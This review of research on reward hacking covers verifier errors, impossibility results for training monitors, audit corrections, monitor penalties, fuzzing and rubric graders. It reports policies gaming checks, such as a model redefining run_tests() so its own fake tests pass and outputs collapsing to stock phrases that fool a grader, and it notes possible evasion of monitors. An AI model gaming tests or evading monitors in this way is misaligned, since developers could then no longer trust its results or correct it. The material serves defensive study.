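If a verifier's errors occur at random, a policy cannot learn to produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error initially occurs. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the response, such as a keyword.

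With random errors, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

J = 1 − (rate of accepted errors) − (rate of false rejections),

where the first rate is the fraction of wrong responses that the verifier accepts and the second the fraction of correct responses that it rejects. If the verifier gives the opposite reward 40% of the time, a correct response earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4. The signal is five times weaker, but it still points in the right direction.

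In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. It reached 75.9% without the noise. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. J also does not fully determine the effect of random noise. In a coding study with J = 0.3, a policy scored 14.6 when most of the errors were acceptances and 16.0 when most were rejections, compared with 20.8 without noise.

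Systematic errors can be much more destructive because the policy controls how often they occur. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted such errors. When the word "python" triggered false acceptance, the policy solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% when it trained with a clean verifier. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", the share solved levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread. The damage depended on how common the trigger was at the start and how much reward it added. In another study, the verifier was a language model that accepted stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

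Some systematic errors give the policy nothing to exploit. When researchers replaced reference answers with mistakes the model tended to make, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The loss grew with the error rate, without a sudden collapse.

The distinction between random and exploitable errors explains many of the conflicting results, but the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of them, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the same set of mathematics problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, though part of the reason may be that the model had seen the problems before. A good score after noisy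 training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the rewards.

### How a hack and a dishonest animal signal spread

Hacks and dishonest animal signals can both spread through variation and selection without anyone intending it, but they spread in somewhat different ways.

A dishonest variant among animals usually spreads because it does better than the honest one, for example by getting the same response with less effort. If two variants were equally fit, selection alone would leave their proportions unchanged, as in Li and colleagues' ideal case. In the three-response example, however, gradient training favors whichever of the hack and the correct response is already more common, even though both earn the same reward. The comparison with animals fits better if the competitors are methods rather than single responses, because a hack that always passes has an advantage over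 honest attempts that often fail.

When one hack succeeds in training, the update can also make similar hacks more likely on prompts where the policy has never tried them. In natural selection, by contrast, a beetle with a dishonest horn can leave many offspring without changing the horns of unrelated beetles. Rejections in training also carry over between prompts, which is how Li and colleagues' model unlearned wrong answers that the check accepted on few prompts.

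Cheating often benefits animals less as it spreads. For example, birds challenge false badges once cheats are common enough. A fixed verifier, however, gives the thousandth hack the same reward as the first. As hacks become more common, they make up more of the accepted responses used in the next update.

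## Which repairs make checks harder to game

The easiest repair would be a monitor that looks for hacks in the record of a training run, for example by checking for a sudden jump in reward. Moya and colleagues prove that no such monitor can be guaranteed to work. Even a record of all the prompts, responses and rewards, and of the policy's parameters at every step, can be identical whether or not the accepted responses contain errors.

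### What the training record cannot show

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns "the middle value" of a list, and every test list has odd length. For lists of even length, one program averages the two middle entries and another returns the upper of the two. Which program is a hack depends on which behavior the developers want, but the verifier gives both a reward of 1 either way. If two training runs start from the same policy and make the same random choices, they will therefore sample the same responses and make the same updates. Their records will be identical even if the developers want the average in one run and the upper entry in the other.

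This rules out guaranteed detection. If the developers would be happy with either program, neither is a hack, but the record is still the same. A monitor given only the record must flag this case as often as one where a program is a hack, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Telling the monitor that a hack exists does not reveal which program is the hack. Any verdict on the upper-entry program is right under one reading of the prompt and wrong under the other. The monitor's error probabilities under the two readings therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is at least one half.

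A controller that sees only the record also can't guarantee what Moya and colleagues call selective control, which means making hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. The upper-entry program is a hack under one reading and correct under the other, so a change to training that makes it rarer may remove correct programs instead of hacks.

Penalties for drifting from the starting model have the same limitation. If K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from that model, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, the probability of a hack can change by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. But the same bound applies to the probability of a correct response, so it limits improvement as much as decline.

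Moya and colleagues illustrate the problem in a simulation with a different penalty, on steep reward gradients. The verifier accepted two groups of responses, A and B, and the researchers judged each run twice, once with A as the correct group and once with B. Without the penalty, all recorded updates were selective with B as the correct group, and none were with A. With the strongest penalty, none were selective with B as the correct group, and on average fewer than a quarter were with A.

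The proofs assume that the verifier stays fixed, that it never rejects a correct response and that the monitor has no information about correctness beyond the verifier's rewards. Allowing false rejections does not help, because it only adds possibilities that the record cannot distinguish. Changing the verifier during a run can help, but only if the new version adds information, as an extra test on a list of even length would.

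In practice, monitors mostly escape the limits because they use information that the rewards do not contain. A programmer who sees a function that only prints "ALL TESTS PASSED" knows that it does not produce ordinals, and a language model used as a monitor may detect this too. Both judgements depend on what the prompt means and what the code does. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor may succeed on a particular task. Their results imply that a repair needs information about correctness from outside the verifier's rewards, so the useful questions about any repair are where that information comes from and how hard it is to obtain.

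### Auditing a sample of accepted responses

An audit directly establishes whether an accepted response is correct. Auditing a sample of these responses may be enough, much as birds can keep false badges rare by challenging badges occasionally.

Pushing the policy away from the hacks that audits find can also make correct responses less likely, because all responses depend on the same parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore propose a projected audit correction, which removes the part of the push that would change the acceptance rate.

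Let g be the direction in which a change of parameters raises acceptance fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of hacks fastest. Ordinary training moves along g. The projected correction subtracts a multiple λ of

h⊥ = h − (g·h/‖g‖²)g,

which is at right angles to g, so for a small step the correction does not affect acceptance. If the verifier accepts every correct response, acceptance is the probability of correct responses plus that of hacks. Any probability that the correction takes from hacks must then go to correct responses.

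For example, suppose a model has two parameters, hacks grow fastest in the direction (1, 1) and correct responses in the direction (2, −1). Then g is their sum, (3, 0), and h⊥ is (0, 1). With λ = 4, the rates of change are:

| Update | Direction | Hacks | Correct responses | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | (3, 0) | +3 | +6 | +9 |
| Subtract 4h | (−1, −4) | −5 | +2 | −3 |
| Subtract 4h⊥ | (3, −4) | −1 | +10 | +9 |

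Without projection, the correction reduces hacks faster but slows the growth of correct responses from 6 to 2. With projection, that growth rises to 10. If λ were below 3, the projected correction would slow the growth of hacks but not reverse it.

Moya and colleagues prove that the projected correction achieves selective control if it is strong enough and the audits cover every hack that the policy produces. Some hacks may remain, because the verifier's rewards keep pushing the policy towards them. If that pressure never exceeds D, the upper bound on the hacked share approaches D/(4λκ) as training continues, where κ measures the correction's effectiveness.

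In simulations with exact gradients, the projected correction reduced hacks and increased correct responses throughout. Without projection, hacks and correct responses both fell at first. Many hacks remained when the audits covered only a small, fixed part of the accepted responses.

The researchers also tried the correction on the digit-replacement task, in which ordinary training had made a small language model almost always copy a misleading hint. They audited each accepted response with a fixed probability, and averaged the results over five runs:

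| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction without projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction without projection | One quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | One quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The audits mattered much more than the projection. Projection sped up learning at first. With full auditing, the model was correct 85.0% of the time after five rounds with projection and 65.6% without it, but this advantage had disappeared by the end of the 20 rounds.

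Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run of 320 responses. A program supplied the labels without error, which was possible only because the task has known answers. At the same rate, a run of 10 million responses would need more than 2 million audits. Experts who read programs or arguments would also make mistakes. A lower rate would save labour, but each audited hack would have to count for more, which would make the correction noisier.

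The condition for honest costly signals makes this weighting necessary. Suppose an accepted response earns 1, an audit examines a fraction ρ of accepted responses, and the policy loses k for each hack the audit finds. A hack then earns 1 − ρk on average, which is negative only if k exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.25, the penalty must exceed 4. Moya and colleagues likewise weight each audited hack by 1/ρ.

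Auditing therefore makes acceptance resemble a costly signal rather than an index, because it adds a penalty for faking that correct responses do not incur. The verifier itself remains as easy to fool as before, so auditing strengthens none of the three premises of the index comparison (only route, no tampering, right quality) for the verifier alone. But an auditor that judges the intended task can catch a failure of any of them. A hack can still earn a reward if nobody audits it or if the auditor makes the same mistake as the verifier.

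### Penalising what a monitor flags

An automatic monitor can examine every response more cheaply than an expert, but less accurately. One open-source benchmark tested how accurate such a monitor has to be. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems whose verifier called a function named `run_tests()`. The model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

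The untrained model tried this in 0.09% of its responses, but in every run without an intervention, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79% of the model's programs passed only its own tests. Another 14% were correct but replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers compared two ways to use a monitor that flags responses. A penalty subtracts reward from flagged responses, while screening leaves them out of the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both methods produced models that programmed better than models trained on the same problems without the loophole, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

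Screening removed successful hacks, but programs that solved the problem and also replaced the tests still earned a reward. The policy therefore kept learning to replace the tests, and a small amount of hacking remained.

Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. When the researchers reversed 10% of a perfect monitor's verdicts at random, the model began hacking in one of three penalty runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. A linear probe on the model's internal activations was only about 80% accurate during training, yet a penalty based on it kept hacking at 0%. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, was about 50% accurate but caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. A penalty based on its verdicts still protected against hacking, but the model learned less programming because the judge also flagged many legitimate programs. With screening based on the same judge, two of three runs ended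 in hacking.

The failure at 90% accuracy shows why the size of a penalty matters. A correct program earned 3.5, made up of 3 for correctness and 0.5 for its format. An honest failure earned 0.5, and so did a hack that the monitor caught. Since the monitor missed a tenth of the hacks, a hack earned on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

Hacking therefore earned a higher average reward than failing honestly. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1, but it would also have increased the penalty for every correct program that the monitor flagged by mistake.

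A policy trained against a monitor can learn to fool both the monitor and the verifier. In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy dropped by about 16 points from the start to the end of training. In one of these runs, the programs grew to more than 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the judge was less accurate on long programs. Too few runs ended in hacking to establish that the policy had learned to evade the monitors.

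The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which they ask the model to use the exploit during training and drop the request afterwards, so that the model may learn to hack only when told to. Results varied greatly between runs, and the prompt that worked best also reduced programming performance the most.

A simpler repair for this loophole is to load the real tests after the policy's program or keep them in a separate process. This makes the tests harder to tamper with and adds almost no overhead, and a model trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time. A monitor is more useful against loopholes developers haven't found, if it can detect them.

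### Attacking the verifier before training

Developers can also look for loopholes before a policy learns to exploit them. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find the ones it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies fuzzing to verifiers by giving the same responses, many of them deliberately wrong, to a permissive verifier and a stricter one. A response that only the permissive verifier accepts is a possible exploit.

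The experiments covered answers to arithmetic problems, short Python programs and tool calls, the structured messages with which a model asks other software to act. The permissive verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong answers, 56% of the wrong programs and 87% of the wrong tool calls. Adding checks one at a time shows which ones helped:

| Verifier | What it does, with each row adding to the one before | Wrong responses accepted |
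|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Takes the first number it finds | 100 of 120 |
| Arithmetic | Requires a marked final answer | 28 of 120 |
| Arithmetic | Rejects contradictory final answers | 28 of 120 |
| Arithmetic | Requires a close numerical match | 0 of 120 |
| Programs | Accepts printed output as evidence | 55 of 100 |
| Programs | Requires the function to return the right value | 26 of 100 |
| Programs | Adds hidden tests | 0 of 100 |

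For programs, rejecting printed output closed a loophole in the checker and removed 29 accepted errors, while hidden tests caught the 26 that weak tests had let through. For tool calls, checking the values in each message as well as its fields was the most effective step, and it halved the accepted errors from 374 to 187 out of 500.

The author planted all these defects, and the stricter verifiers target the same ones. The zeros in the table therefore show that the fixes work against known defects, but the verifiers may have others. The experiments also used a simple learner that chose among ready-made arithmetic responses, rather than training a language model. The learner reached an average reward of 0.97 with the permissive verifier, but the stricter one accepted only 17% of its choices.

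The author also tested existing open-source software. The answer checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten mentioned the right value somewhere in the text but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on what the task requires. A stricter checker built on SymPy, a mathematics library, accepted none of the 60. It could interpret only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify, which the author presents as a drawback of strictness. But both checkers accepted all 40 correct responses, so the stricter one rejected no correct answers in this test, though it might with other answer formats.

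A third program, jsonschema, checks whether a message has the required structure. It rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them. A verifier can therefore accept few errors without ever running the check that matters.

Fuzzing needs little computing power, and these experiments ran without specialised hardware. Most of the work is writing a stricter verifier and thinking of bad responses. Closing a loophole, such as a verifier accepting printed output, strengthens the no-tampering premise, and more precise checks strengthen the only-route premise. Comparing the original verifier with the stricter one still misses errors that both accept. Vamshi and Yang's audit of Lean proofs compared two checks in much the same way, so it has the same limit.

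### Hidden and freshly generated tests

Hidden tests keep a program from passing by storing expected outputs given in the prompt. In a small comparison in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a verifier that used visible tests and accepted printed output passed all 20 programs, 4 correct and 16 wrong. A stricter verifier with hidden tests passed only the 4 correct ones.

Drawing new tests for every response helps more than hiding a fixed set, because it changes a faulty program's average reward. A fixed suite that misses the mistake in the ordinal function rewards that function every time. With 20 new random tests for each response, the same function gets an average reward of only 0.67, so training favours a correct program.

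Fresh tests in effect turn a systematic error into a random one. The verifier still usually accepts the faulty program, but the policy can no longer reliably exploit a particular gap in the tests. Helff and colleagues' stricter verifier, which renamed the trains, uses the same idea. The method is weak against rare faults. With 20 fresh tests, a program that fails on one input in a million receives an average reward of 0.99998, which is too close to 1 for training to correct the fault.

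Each new input also needs a known correct output. A reference program can supply it for a standard function, but developers often train models on problems for which they have no trusted program. Automatically generated tests may be wrong, as some were in Zhang's experiment.

Hidden and fresh tests strengthen the only-route premise by checking more of the intended behaviour. They don't strengthen the other two premises, so loopholes in the checker still work and code that no one can maintain still passes.

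### A stronger grader for the same rubric

No program can decide whether an answer to an open-ended question in medicine or science is good, so developers may instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model mark each one as met or unmet. Researchers can then make the grader stronger without changing anything else.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and compared the graders' verdicts with those of a panel of three leading models from different companies. On answers written before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong grader agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

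Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

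The strong grader reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. High agreement before training was a poor predictor of how many newly credited answers would be wrong, because training selects the answers that the grader overrates.

Part of the rise under the weak grader may be due to chance, because graders sometimes change their verdict on similar answers, and such changes make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. But scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also point to a loss of quality. With the weak grader, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong grader it rose until the end.

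The weak grader gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, assumed an answer had made a point it left unstated, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. A stronger grader therefore leaves fewer mistakes to exploit, but they are of the same kinds.

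A panel of three leading models is expensive to consult throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy answer questions with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to give the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end.

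The measure needs no outside judge during training, but it does not contradict Moya and colleagues' limits, because it relies on the policy's own understanding of the rubric, which comes partly from earlier training, and offers no guarantee. The gap correlated strongly with the panel's score within each run (0.91 to 0.97), but two curves that rise and then level off often correlate. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, so they could not tell how much the timing would vary between runs.

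Even a perfect grader would not fix a bad rubric. After medical training with the strong grader, the trained model's answers were compared with the original model's by a panel of three models. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. The panel members may share a bias toward short answers, but they also rated the trained model's answers lower for factual correctness, which suggests that the answers got worse in more than style.

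A better grader thus strengthens the only-route premise but uses more computation for every answer, while the right-quality premise depends on the rubric. In a sample of 500 of these rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% depended on whether its claims were true or whether it avoided something undesirable. Criteria that reward inclusion are easier to write, because an expert can list the facts a good answer should include but not every way it could mislead. A model can meet many of these criteria by adding another relevant fact or a standard disclaimer, and even a grader that applied the rubric perfectly would reward it for doing so.
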